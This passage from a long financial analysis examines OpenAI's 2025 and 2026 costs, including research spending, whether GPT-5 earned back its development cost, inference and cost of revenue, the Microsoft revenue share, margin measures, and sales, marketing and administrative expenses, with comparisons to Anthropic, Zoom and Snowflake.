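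**Products and hardware.** OpenAI was also developing new consumer products, a device and its own AI chip. The Financial Times reports that it shelved many of its costlier "side quests", including the video generator Sora, after Altman told staff to concentrate on the chatbot. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that generating videos for users of Sora's second version cost roughly $250 million, though OpenAI may have booked that as a cost of serving customers rather than as research. It would take about ten projects of that size to fill a gap of $2.6 billion.

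The audited total is $4.3 billion higher than the estimate by Sevilla and colleagues. They estimated $8.9 billion for all research computing, which is $1.7 billion less than OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft alone. Either they underestimated computing or the Microsoft payments included something else. The other $2.6 billion of the difference is the remainder in the table. Higher staff costs and rent to other cloud companies seem the most likely explanations, but outsiders can't separate the two without the notes to the accounts.

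### Whether GPT-5 earned back its research cost

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Sevilla and colleagues used those four months to ask whether a leading model earns enough to pay for its own development. OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so they counted everything the company sold in that period, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions. Their estimates are rounded:

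| GPT-5's four months as the main model | Billions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference for paying and free users | 4 |
| Staff not working on research | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Research and development in the four months before release | 5 |

Revenue minus inference costs leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion. Other running costs take up nearly all of that, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research spending. Sevilla and colleagues give a central estimate of −5% for this operating margin, with a 90% range from −30% to +10%. Their estimate leaves out the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft, about 20%. Including it would result in a clear loss.

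GPT-5's research cost is harder to estimate because the model benefited from OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, and some of the work done for it will benefit later ones. Sevilla and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow period, from the release of OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, on 16 April until the release of GPT-5. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in those months. GPT-5's gross profit covered well under half of that, and its profit after the other running costs covered almost none of it.

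The leaked accounts allow a check on this. Reported research spending was $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves $12.5 billion for the second. Assuming an even daily rate within each half, OpenAI spent about $5.3 billion between those dates. This almost exactly matches the figure Sevilla and colleagues calculated, though partly by luck. Their total for the year was too low, but they assigned too large a share of it to this period. They gave it 35%, although it covers only 31% of the year and falls mostly in the first half, when spending was lower.

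Their estimate of the operating result also looks reasonable. The audited figures for 2025 show a loss before research of $1.7 billion, or 13% of revenue, which is within their range. Their gross margin estimate of about 30% may be too low, since the statements imply 43% for the year. But even at 43%, GPT-5's gross profit would have been only about $2.6 billion, half the research cost.

GPT-5 fell short of $5.3 billion in gross profit largely because OpenAI replaced it after four months. At its average monthly revenue of nearly $1.5 billion, it would have needed eight to twelve months to earn that much, depending on which margin is right. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the early replacement to competition, noting that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the GPT-5 base model within three months.

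They also repeated the calculation over a longer period that includes GPT-5.2. By early March 2026, the whole family had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against more than $7 billion in development costs. They thought the family might break even with three more months of sales if the cost estimate was about right. The result therefore depends heavily on whether GPT-5.2 counts as a continuation of GPT-5 or as a new model that OpenAI needed to keep its customers.

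### Whether OpenAI could cut its research spending

Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have offered a more hopeful account, in which each model earns back its development cost and the company reports a loss only because it is already paying for a bigger successor. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model that brings in $2 billion the next year after running costs. If the lab spends $5 billion on the successor that year, it reports a $3 billion loss even though the first model earned twice its development cost. Sevilla and colleagues set out to test this account.

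If this is how OpenAI works, its research spending is an investment in growth, like a profitable retailer's spending on new shops. The company could then become profitable by halting its expansion and selling the models it already has. The opposing view is that research is a running cost, because a frontier model loses its commercial value within months and a lab must keep replacing it just to keep its customers.

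GPT-5 fits the second view better, but it is only one model, and the result depends on the dates chosen. A broader test avoids that choice by comparing each year's research spending with the following year's gross profit, which gives the research time to produce something customers will pay for. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research in 2024, and its gross profit in 2025 was $5.57 billion. It spent $19.18 billion on research in 2025, and its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $22.4 billion. If the reported first-quarter margin of 39% held throughout those nine months, gross profit was about $8.7 billion. In neither case did gross profit come close to covering both the research and the other costs of running the company.

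This test is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because research from 2024 can keep earning money after 2025, and lessons from failed experiments remain useful after a model is retired. But the longer OpenAI takes to recover its research costs, the more it depends on keeping its customers, which is difficult if it stops improving its models.

Anthropic's prospectus also supports the view that research is a running cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Prospectuses must warn investors about risks, so they tend to be pessimistic. But Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so it had less need to make excuses for its research spending.

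The case for cutting only part of the budget is stronger. OpenAI had already dropped some projects, including Sora, so it evidently didn't consider all of its development work essential. Denain and Wu's findings also suggest that if most research computing goes into finding out what works, a lab could spend much less by copying other labs' results. Published papers make this easier, as does training on the output of a rival's model. MiniMax's higher share for final runs is what one would expect from a company that copies, but Z.ai's lower share isn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

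However, OpenAI might not keep its $13 billion in sales if it gave up its place at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Those companies differ from OpenAI in many other ways, including their home market and prices, so the gap doesn't measure how much revenue OpenAI would lose by falling behind. But it does make it risky to assume that sales would hold up.

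How long a model can earn money depends heavily on what competitors do. If OpenAI alone stopped developing new models, its customers could move to Claude or Gemini once those were clearly better. If every leading lab slowed down at once, each model would stay competitive for longer and have more time to earn back its cost. Sevilla and colleagues mention other things that could lengthen a model's commercial life, such as business contracts that are harder to leave and future models that learn continuously from a customer's work. Either would make research more like the investment that Altman and Amodei describe.

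Relative to revenue, OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2025 was not clearly higher than Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates, from Anthropic's late projections for the year, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing against revenue of $4.5 billion, or 91 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft came to 81 cents per dollar. Rent to other suppliers would raise OpenAI's figure, but it would need to have spent another $1.3 billion to match Anthropic's ratio. Investors have still sometimes seen the size of OpenAI's research budget as a lack of discipline. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, contrasts Anthropic's restraint with OpenAI's ferocious spending on computing and reports weaker demand for OpenAI's shares as a result.

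Anthropic later came close to covering its costs without cutting its computing budget, mainly because its revenue grew even faster than its computing costs. In 2025, it spent about $1.51 on computing, for research and customers together, per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI, or about 59 cents per dollar of revenue. Over that time, its computing costs were growing roughly fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Dina reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for Anthropic that quarter and −109% for OpenAI.

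OpenAI could follow the same path. Sevilla and colleagues consider it quite possible that AI companies will become profitable, and point to the ride-hailing company Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Including stock pay, OpenAI's operating losses of $20.9 billion in 2025 and roughly $35 billion in the first nine months of 2026 already total about $56 billion. Investors who keep funding losses on that scale are betting that revenue will outgrow research spending, since there is little reason, based on the evidence from GPT-5, to expect that OpenAI could simply stop that spending.

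## Cost of revenue: $7.5 billion to run the models for users

OpenAI's cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. TechSpot attributes the increase to inference, the computing that produces answers for users, which is very likely the main reason. Microsoft received $6.05 billion (81%) of the 2025 total. The other $1.45 billion probably went to other cloud companies and to smaller delivery costs such as customer support and payment fees.

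However, cost of revenue can't include all of OpenAI's inference costs. Muppidi (2026), in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts*, reports from the company's financial forecasts that inference cost $8.4 billion in 2025, with $4.5 billion spent on paying customers and $3.9 billion on free users. If those figures are right, OpenAI recorded at least $0.9 billion of inference under other cost lines. The amount is much larger if cost of revenue also includes the share of sales OpenAI owes Microsoft.

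### How requests turn into costs

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. When a request arrives, the model processes all of its tokens together and then writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the model. The chips doing this work serve many users at once, so the cost of one answer is roughly:

Cost = tokens ÷ tokens per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

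If a chip generates 1,000 tokens a second across all its users and rents for $2 an hour, it generates 3.6 million tokens an hour, enough for 7,200 answers of 500 tokens at about 0.03 cents each. If a reasoning model first generates 10,000 tokens of working, the same answer costs about 20 times as much. These speeds and prices are illustrative, but at $2 an hour, $8.4 billion would rent about 480,000 chips day and night for a year.

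Inference costs, unlike training costs, rise with use, but not exactly in proportion. OpenAI has to rent enough chips for the busiest hours, so it pays for some that are idle the rest of the time. Better software also lets each chip handle more tokens.

More use doesn't always bring in more revenue. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models generally pay per token, so their payments rise with the cost of serving them. But a ChatGPT subscriber pays the same monthly price for ten questions or a thousand, and free users brought in almost nothing in 2025, before OpenAI introduced advertising. According to Muppidi, only about 5% of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users pay, and serving each of the others cost about $4.50 for the year.

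### Whether the line includes Microsoft's revenue share

*OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) describes an agreement that gives Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Most reporting uses the same rate, though TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* notes that neither company has confirmed it. Twenty percent of OpenAI's $13.07 billion revenue is $2.61 billion.

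Sevilla and colleagues write that such a payment would normally count as a cost of revenue under US accounting rules. If OpenAI follows that practice and owes the full 20%, $4.89 billion of its cost of revenue is left for everything else. That would cover the $4.5 billion of inference for paying customers and about $0.4 billion of other delivery costs, leaving nothing for serving free users.

The amount OpenAI records may be less than 20% of its revenue, because Microsoft also shares revenue with OpenAI. A source told TechCrunch that Microsoft pays OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from the search engine Bing and from the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Documents that Zitron published in November 2025 show revenue-share payments to Microsoft of $454.7 million for the first half of that year, or 10.6% of the $4.3 billion in revenue that Palazzolo and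 colleagues reported for the same months. TechCrunch's source said the payments were net amounts.

| Revenue share included in cost of revenue | Amount ($bn) | Left in the whole line ($bn) | Left in Microsoft's part ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| At the 10.6% rate | 1.4 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| At the full 20% | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

No published source shows which row is right. Zitron lists the payments to Microsoft by cost line but does not say what each payment was for.

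Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have since capped the total payments under their agreement and limited them to the years through 2030. When OpenAI restructured in late 2025, Microsoft also said it would receive the money over a longer period. Even if OpenAI pays later, it would normally still record the cost in the year of the sales.

### Gross margin, adjusted gross margin and compute margin

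Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue:

Gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

Gross margin in the leaked statements rose from 28% in 2024, or (3.70 − 2.65) ÷ 3.70, to 43% in 2025, or (13.07 − 7.5) ÷ 13.07. Four months before the leak, The Information had reported a fall from 40% to 33%. It had also reported a *compute margin* of about 70% for October 2025. All of these figures can be correct, because they subtract different costs from revenue.

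| Measure for 2025 | Costs subtracted | Costs ($bn) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute margin, whole year (derived) | Inference for paying customers | 4.5 | 66% |
| Gross margin in the statements | Cost of revenue | 7.5 | 43% |
| Margin after all inference (derived) | Inference for paying and free users | 8.4 | 36% |
| Adjusted gross margin | All inference and probably some smaller costs | 8.8 | 33% |

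The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) calls the 33% an adjusted margin, which means OpenAI chose what to count. This margin implies costs of about $8.8 billion, only $0.4 billion more than the total cost of inference. Those costs therefore cover free users but can't include a $2.6 billion revenue share.

The compute margin leaves out free users. The Information reported that it rose from roughly 35% in January 2024 to about 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025, which is consistent with the 66% average in the table. The figures came from an unnamed person. In *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*, Bergen (2025) writes that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not released them and declined to comment further. Bergen adds that OpenAI had a better compute margin than Anthropic on paid accounts, while Anthropic spent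 more efficiently on servers overall. Free use is one likely reason for the difference.

The compute margin can be used to check what OpenAI's cost of revenue contains. If it is mainly inference for paying customers and a 20% revenue share, adding 20 percentage points to the gross margin should give roughly the compute margin. For 2024 the sum is 48%, and the compute margin rose from 35% to 52% during that year. For 2025 the sum is 63%, and the compute margin rose from 52% to 70%. The 2025 sum is slightly below the year's average compute margin of 66%, as we would expect if cost of revenue also includes some support costs and fees.

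This is the best available evidence that cost of revenue includes the revenue share and excludes most free use, but it is circumstantial. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that free users cost only $2.9 billion. Adding that to the $4.5 billion for paying customers gives $7.4 billion, which matches the audited $7.5 billion just as well without any revenue share. The $3.9 billion that Muppidi reports for free users is probably more reliable, since it comes from OpenAI's own forecasts, and it brings the total to $8.4 billion, which is too high.

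Zitron had long maintained that OpenAI loses money even on customers who pay. Obsolete argues that a gross margin of 43% disproves this and shows that ChatGPT earns far more than it costs to serve, free users included. The claim about paying customers holds up well, because even after $4.5 billion of inference and a full revenue share of $2.6 billion, OpenAI kept about 46 cents of each dollar they paid. The broader claim depends on whether cost of revenue includes the $3.9 billion spent on free users. If it doesn't, adding that amount lowers the overall margin from 43% to about 13%, and OpenAI only narrowly covered the cost of serving everyone.

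*烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) compares the 39% gross margin in the first quarter of 2026 with 33% a year earlier, so the margin may have improved since early 2025 but fallen from the 43% for all of 2025. The article also reports $8.6 billion in research and development costs for the quarter, a figure missing from other reports on that period. That is about 57% of total costs, almost the same share as in 2025.

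### Why the 2025 margin fell short of the forecast

OpenAI expected an adjusted gross margin of 46% in 2025, but the actual margin was 33%. On revenue of about $13 billion, a 46% margin would have meant costs of $7.0 billion, and actual costs were about $1.7 billion higher. Muppidi reports that inference cost $8.4 billion, while OpenAI had forecast $6.6 billion in the summer. That $1.8 billion overrun is enough to explain the whole margin shortfall.

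OpenAI told investors that it had bought expensive computing power at the last minute because demand for its chatbots and models was higher than expected. *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO* (Zitron, 2026) quotes The Information's account of that presentation. Cloud companies usually charge less for servers reserved well ahead, so a company that underestimates demand pays more for the servers it did not reserve. Muppidi notes that the average price of rented computing fell during 2025, which makes a worsening margin more surprising.

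The higher price is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the unexpected demand brought in little extra money. The Decoder reports that OpenAI beat its revenue forecast by only $100 million. Much of the extra use must therefore have come from free users, or from subscribers who used ChatGPT more for the same monthly fee. OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of the year and reached 910 million, so the extra use did not come from an unexpectedly large number of users.

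Heavier use per person fits the overrun better. Muppidi mentions reasoning models, the video generator Sora and GPT-4o's image generator, which became popular for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. OpenAI let people try such features freely before it introduced limits. Sora alone can't have been the main cause, because Sevilla and colleagues estimate that its second version cost $250 million, about a seventh of the overrun. No source separates the effect of higher prices from that of heavier use.

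Zitron asks whether a company that always has to buy extra computing at a worse margin can ever make a profit. OpenAI could avoid the higher price by reserving more computing in advance, but it would risk reserving too much. Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them. In an interview that Zitron quotes, Amodei said that if Anthropic ordered enough for $1 trillion of revenue but earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Overpaying for some computing at short notice is a much smaller mistake. Anthropic also expected its 2025 gross margin to be 10 points below its earlier goal.

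### Where the cost of free users went

OpenAI could have recorded the $3.9 billion cost of free users under cost of revenue, sales and marketing, or research and development. Its payments to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, provide a rough test of which category it used.

| Cost line, 2025 | Paid to Microsoft ($bn) | Paid to others ($bn) | Room for $3.9 billion of free use |
|---|---|---|---|
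| Cost of revenue | 6.05 | 1.45 | At most $3.0 billion, or $0.4 billion with a full revenue share |
| Sales and marketing | 0.53 | 5.20 | Yes, but mostly outside Microsoft |
| Research and development | 10.59 | 8.59 | Yes |

Businesses generally count the cost of serving free users as **sales and marketing**, according to someone who runs an inference company, writing in a Hacker News discussion around a comment by simonw. They treat free use as a cost of acquiring customers, which also keeps it out of the gross margin. A forum comment is weak evidence for what OpenAI does, but Sevilla and colleagues came to the same view from an inconsistency in press reports. The Information first put OpenAI's 2024 sales and marketing costs at $300 million, but later wrote that the $2 billion spent in the first half of 2025 was nearly double the 2024 total, which implies at least $1 billion for 2024. Sevilla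 and colleagues suggest that the higher number includes inference for free users.

The audited figure for 2024, $1.11 billion, matches the later report. But the lower number came from a breakdown that listed $700 million of salaries separately and left out stock pay, so the pay of sales and marketing staff could explain part of the difference.

The payments to Microsoft are a bigger problem for the idea that the sales and marketing line includes all free use. Microsoft received only $527 million of that line, so OpenAI would have run at least 86% of free use on other companies' servers, even though Microsoft received most of the cost of revenue. That split would be odd, because free and paying ChatGPT users share much of the same product. OpenAI could have sent free users' requests to newer suppliers, but no source reports that it did.

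**Research and development**, by contrast, has plenty of room for the cost of free users, but the accounting is harder to justify. If $3.4 billion of Microsoft's $10.59 billion in that line paid for free users, $7.2 billion was left for research computing. That is reasonably close to the estimate of $8.3 billion by Sevilla and colleagues, which also covers other suppliers. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion points out that free users produce data that helps researchers, which might justify counting part of the cost as research. But most of the computing answers people's questions, and an auditor would probably object to calling all of it research.

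OpenAI may well have divided the cost among several lines. The division doesn't change the $20.92 billion operating loss, but it does change what appears to have caused it. Moving $3.4 billion out of research would reduce research from 56% of total costs to 46%. Serving paying and free users together cost $8.4 billion, or 25% of total costs, compared with 22% for the cost of revenue line. With a full revenue share, the total is $11 billion, or 32%.

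OpenAI expected free use to account for a smaller share of its inference spending. Muppidi reports that the company planned to spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, with 34% going to nonpaying users, down from 46% in 2025. For 2030, it projected spending roughly $85 billion, with 6% going to nonpaying users. Free use would therefore cost $4.8 billion in 2026 and about $5.1 billion in 2030, even though OpenAI hoped to have three times as many weekly users by then. To meet that projection, OpenAI would need either a much lower cost per free user or many more paying users.

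### The inference figures from November 2025

Seven months before the annual statements leaked, Zitron published much higher figures for inference in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*. The figures came from documents on OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. He also estimated OpenAI's revenue by dividing the revenue-share payments by 20%.

| Billions of US dollars | Inference on Azure | Revenue share paid | Revenue implied at 20% | Revenue from other sources |
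|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.77 | 0.49 | 2.47 | 3.70 |
| January–June 2025 | 5.02 | 0.45 | 2.27 | 4.3 |
| July–September 2025 | 3.65 | 0.41 | 2.06 | – |
| First nine months of 2025 | 8.67 | 0.87 | 4.33 | – |

The $8.67 billion for nine months of inference is more than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue for 2025, and $2.6 billion more than Microsoft's part of it. If inference spending in the last quarter only matched the quarter before, the year's total was about $12.3 billion. Payment timing doesn't explain the difference, since Zitron says the documents assign costs to the quarter in which OpenAI used the computing, regardless of when it paid.

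The cost of serving free users, recorded under sales and marketing, can't explain it either. Microsoft received $6.62 billion outside research, including $42 million for administration. Even if all of that was for inference, research and development would have to include at least $2 billion of the nine-month figure and about $5.7 billion of the estimated annual total.

Recording the $3.9 billion cost of free users under research would explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's researchers also run a lot of inference, and the Azure figures would include all of it if Microsoft's records grouped computing by the type of work rather than by who it was for. The remaining $1.8 billion, or $4.4 billion if Microsoft's part of cost of revenue also contains a full revenue share, would fit easily within its $10.59 billion for research.

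The Azure series may also measure something other than the cost OpenAI recorded, perhaps because the documents valued computing at a different price from the one OpenAI paid. In 2024, the series showed $3.77 billion of inference, more than OpenAI's entire $2.65 billion cost of revenue. Its figures are roughly twice those in other reports for both periods, which gave $2 billion of inference for 2024 and $2.5 billion of cost of revenue for the first half of 2025. The similar ratio in both periods suggests a difference in definition more than a rapidly growing hidden cost.

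The revenue figures in the same article are another reason for caution. For the first half of 2025, the implied revenue is little more than half of what OpenAI told its shareholders. Zitron acknowledged the conflict and warned that his data might be missing payments from Microsoft to OpenAI. The audited total of $13.07 billion for the year confirms that the implied revenue was far too low. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* criticises him for using this calculation to accuse OpenAI of misleading investors, but credits him with the later scoop.

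The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* repeats TechCrunch's explanation that revenue sharing works in both directions, but this probably explains only part of the gap. In the first half of 2025, 20% of OpenAI's revenue would have been $860 million, about $405 million more than the documents show. The audited accounts show that Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in the whole year. Revenue sharing in both directions would explain the whole gap only if OpenAI deducted some of what Microsoft owed it before recording those payments, or if the 20% does not apply to all of OpenAI's revenue.

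The November Azure data also had weaker support than the audited annual figures, which insiders confirmed to the Financial Times. Zitron discussed the data with one of the newspaper's reporters before publishing it, and Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment. Where the two conflict, the audited figures are the better guide to what OpenAI spent on serving customers. The Azure data probably covers a wider category of computing, much of which OpenAI recorded as research.

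## Sales, marketing and administration: $7.3 billion

Sales and marketing was the only cost line that grew faster than OpenAI's revenue in 2025. It made up 17% of total costs, but if sales and marketing spending had stayed at its 2024 level without reducing revenue, the operating loss would have grown 38% less than it did.

Known advertising campaigns explain only a small part of the increase from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion. They cost tens of millions of dollars, even though OpenAI ran its first television commercial that year. The rest of the spending is hard to trace because only $527 million went to Microsoft, and the leaked figures don't identify who received the other $5.2 billion.

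### Advertising

OpenAI had relied mainly on word of mouth before 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up*. In February 2025 it bought a 60-second Super Bowl spot, which it called its first television ad. McKay, in *OpenAI's Super Bowl Debut Frames AI as Next Chapter in Human Innovation*, puts the cost at about $14 million. If that covers only the airtime, production could have added millions more.

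A longer campaign began on 28 September. It covered nine US markets and the UK, with ads on television, streaming services, billboards and social media, according to Marketing-Interactive. In Campaign Asia's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT campaign inspired by everyday moments*, OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, calls it the first "scaled" brand campaign for ChatGPT. ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT ads go human-first* reports Rouch saying that it cost more than the Super Bowl ad, but gives no figure. ContentGrip gives the end of 2025 as the campaign's end date, while Marketing-Interactive says it runs through 2026. Companies record airtime as an expense when the ad runs, so the cost of airtime for any ads broadcast in 2026 falls outside these accounts.

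The advertising tracker MediaRadar estimated that OpenAI spent $30 million promoting ChatGPT between October 2024 and October 2025, according to the freelance writer Marty Swant. That is about half a percent of OpenAI's sales and marketing expense, though the estimate excludes most of the autumn campaign.

Estimates like this can be far too low. MediaRadar put Google's spending on its Gemini chatbot at nearly $17 million over the same period, while another tracker, iSpot, counted $190.5 million of television ads for Google's AI products in 2025 (Marketing Brew, 2026). The second figure covers more products, but the gap is too wide to treat $30 million as precise.

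Spending by the rest of the industry gives a better idea of the upper limit on OpenAI's advertising. Marketing Brew also gives iSpot's 2025 television totals for Meta, $65.7 million, and Anthropic, $16.5 million. Together with Google's, they come to about $273 million, equal to only 5% of OpenAI's sales and marketing costs. Sensor Tower put US digital advertising for all generative AI apps at over $200 million in the second quarter of 2025, or about $800 million a year at that pace. Adding the $273 million gives roughly $1.07 billion, or 19% of OpenAI's sales and marketing costs. These totals leave out other countries and outdoor ads, but OpenAI would have needed enormous campaigns there to raise that share much.

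The timing also counts against advertising as the main cause. OpenAI had already spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, months before its first large campaign for ChatGPT.

### Staff, discounts and partners

This line normally includes the pay of salespeople, marketers and the staff who help business customers get started, as well as sales commissions. Companies generally spread commissions on long contracts over the expected life of the customer relationship, so signing many new deals can raise the expense for several years.

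The workforce totals for 2025 don't separate OpenAI's sales staff from its researchers. The pay estimates by Sevilla and colleagues imply roughly $3 billion for everyone outside research, including customer support and administration. If those estimates are right, sales and marketing staff cost no more than that.

OpenAI's high pay could make even a modest sales force expensive. If a fifth of an average workforce of 3,000, or 600 people, worked in sales and marketing, they would have cost about $1.4 billion at the company's average pay of about $2.4 million, most of it in shares. Salespeople probably receive less stock than researchers, and at half the average pay the cost would be about $0.7 billion. The headcount of 600 is only an assumption.

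Discounts mostly don't belong in this line. If OpenAI sells a $20 subscription for $10, it records $10 of revenue and no marketing expense. Several of its 2025 promotions worked this way:

- College students in the US and Canada could use ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan, free for about two months in the spring.
- US federal agencies could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each.
- Users in India could have a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan, if they signed up from November.

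The possible revenue OpenAI gave up on these offers never appears as a cost. OpenAI also had to pay for the computing, wherever it recorded that cost. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says the free version of ChatGPT "drives broad adoption", which describes the strategy behind it but not how OpenAI accounts for it.

Partnerships can add marketing costs when a company pays others to resell, preinstall or promote its product. The $527 million that Microsoft received could include such payments, but Zitron doesn't say what it was for. He also found that the Japanese investor SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid it $303 million. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, counts both amounts as revenue, together about 9% of the total, so OpenAI's spending on partners can't be worked out from them.

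### How much of the line remains unexplained

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $0.5 billion on sales and marketing during GPT-5's four months, excluding staff pay and computing for free users. They assumed that this spending had grown in line with revenue since 2024, when it was reported to be $300 million. The same method gives about $1 billion for all of 2025, which would cover advertising, promotions and campaigns aimed at businesses. They were less certain of this cost than of any other, and noted that selling to businesses could have made it much higher.

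| Part of the line | Billions of US dollars | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to Microsoft | 0.5 | Audited, but the purpose is unknown |
| Advertising, promotions and sales campaigns | 1.0 | Outside estimate, extended to the full year |
| Sales and marketing staff | 0.7–1.5 | Illustration based on 600 people |
| Unexplained | 2.7–3.5 | Subtraction |

Even with these rough estimates, about half or more of the $5.73 billion remains unexplained. Only the Microsoft payments and MediaRadar's $30 million don't depend on assumptions about growth or staffing, and they leave $5.2 billion, or 90%, unexplained.

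The $3.9 billion cost of serving free users would more than fill the gap in the table, but only if OpenAI ran most of that computing outside Microsoft's data centres. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) treats the rise in sales and marketing spending as a sign of how aggressively the company was trying to expand its user base. That is plausible if the line includes much of the cost of free use, since advertising spending alone was too small to support that interpretation.

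The audited accounts probably include OpenAI's total advertising expense, since US accounting rules require companies to disclose it in the notes, but Zitron hasn't published the figure. EconoTimes reported on 1 December 2026 that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, so its prospectus could make the figure public within months.

### Comparison with Zoom and Snowflake

OpenAI's sales and marketing spending rose from 30% of revenue in 2024 to 44% in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues put the share at 27% to 35% for the established software companies Adobe, Intuit, Salesforce and ServiceNow, and at 9% to 15% for Microsoft and Oracle. But young companies often spend a larger share because they are still finding customers and have less revenue to cover the cost.

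Zoom and Snowflake make a fairer comparison because both were growing very quickly. Zoom, the video-calling company, had a huge number of free users, as OpenAI does, and its revenue more than quadrupled during the pandemic. Snowflake sells data storage and analysis to businesses and relies much more on a sales force. The figures come from their annual reports for the year to January 2021.

| Company and year | Revenue growth | Sales and marketing as a share of revenue, year before | Same share, this year | Sales and marketing per dollar of added revenue |
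|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 253% | 30% | 44% | $0.61 |
| Zoom, to January 2021 | 326% | 55% | 26% | $0.34 |
| Snowflake, to January 2021 | 124% | 111% | 81% | $1.46 |

OpenAI's 44% is not unusual for a company growing this fast, but its sales and marketing costs grew much faster than its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues note that these costs typically grow more slowly than revenue, as they did at Zoom and Snowflake.

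One possible reason is that OpenAI had only just begun conventional selling in 2024. ChatGPT spread largely without advertising, so the 30% may have been unusually low, and OpenAI may have built in 2025 the sales organisation that Snowflake already had. Accounting could also be a reason. If the line includes the whole $3.9 billion for free users, the remaining costs were only 14% of revenue. Zoom appears to have counted free use under cost of revenue instead, because its gross margin fell from 81% to 69% in its boom year, partly as a result of a surge in free use.

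The last column divides each company's sales and marketing costs by the revenue it added that year. OpenAI spent 61 cents for each dollar of added revenue, more than Zoom but less than half as much as Snowflake, so the spending doesn't look wasteful by this measure. After the direct cost of serving customers, OpenAI kept about 48 cents of each added dollar, so it would need roughly 15 months to earn back the 61 cents. PitchBook reports that 41% of subscribers leave within a year, so OpenAI must keep winning new ones to hold its revenue steady. The calculation also counts all of the growth as a result of marketing, including growth from users who would have come anyway.

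### General and administrative costs

General and administrative costs rose from $907 million to $1.57 billion. Only $42 million of that went to Microsoft, so computing was a small part of it. This category normally covers legal, finance, management, human resources, insurance and part of the office rent, but Zitron doesn't give a breakdown.

OpenAI was fighting several expensive lawsuits in 2025. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and the New York Times and several authors were suing over copyright. Besides lawyers' fees, a company has to record the cost of losing or settling a case once a payment is probable and it can estimate the amount. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle with authors for $1.5 billion. OpenAI's total administrative expense was barely larger than that, so it almost certainly includes no settlement of similar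 size.

OpenAI spent much of the year negotiating its corporate restructuring with Microsoft and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which added work for lawyers, bankers and valuation specialists. The fees for that work would belong in this line. The far larger revaluation of investors' rights that accompanied the restructuring is not part of the operating loss, because it is recorded further down the income statement.

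Sevilla and colleagues assumed that legal, office and administrative costs would grow to between 1.6 and 2 times their 2024 level. The audited costs grew to 1.7 times, so the increase looks normal. Sevilla and colleagues started from a lower 2024 figure, $600 million rather than the audited $907 million. Their figure came from the same press breakdown as the $300 million for marketing, and the salaries and stock pay missing from that breakdown could explain most of the difference.

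Administration fell from 7% to 5% of total costs because much of the work doesn't grow with the business. OpenAI needs one board and one set of audited accounts whether it sells $4 billion or $13 billion of services, and defending a lawsuit costs about the same either way. Computing and selling costs, by contrast, rose with the number of users and the size of the models. Administration also fell from 25% to 12% of revenue, the same percentage Zoom spent in its boom year.

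## Rented computing power and the $17.2 billion paid to Microsoft

Computing power probably cost OpenAI between $15 billion and $19 billion in 2025, roughly half of its $34 billion in total costs. The income statement has no line for computing power, so any estimate has to combine parts of other lines.

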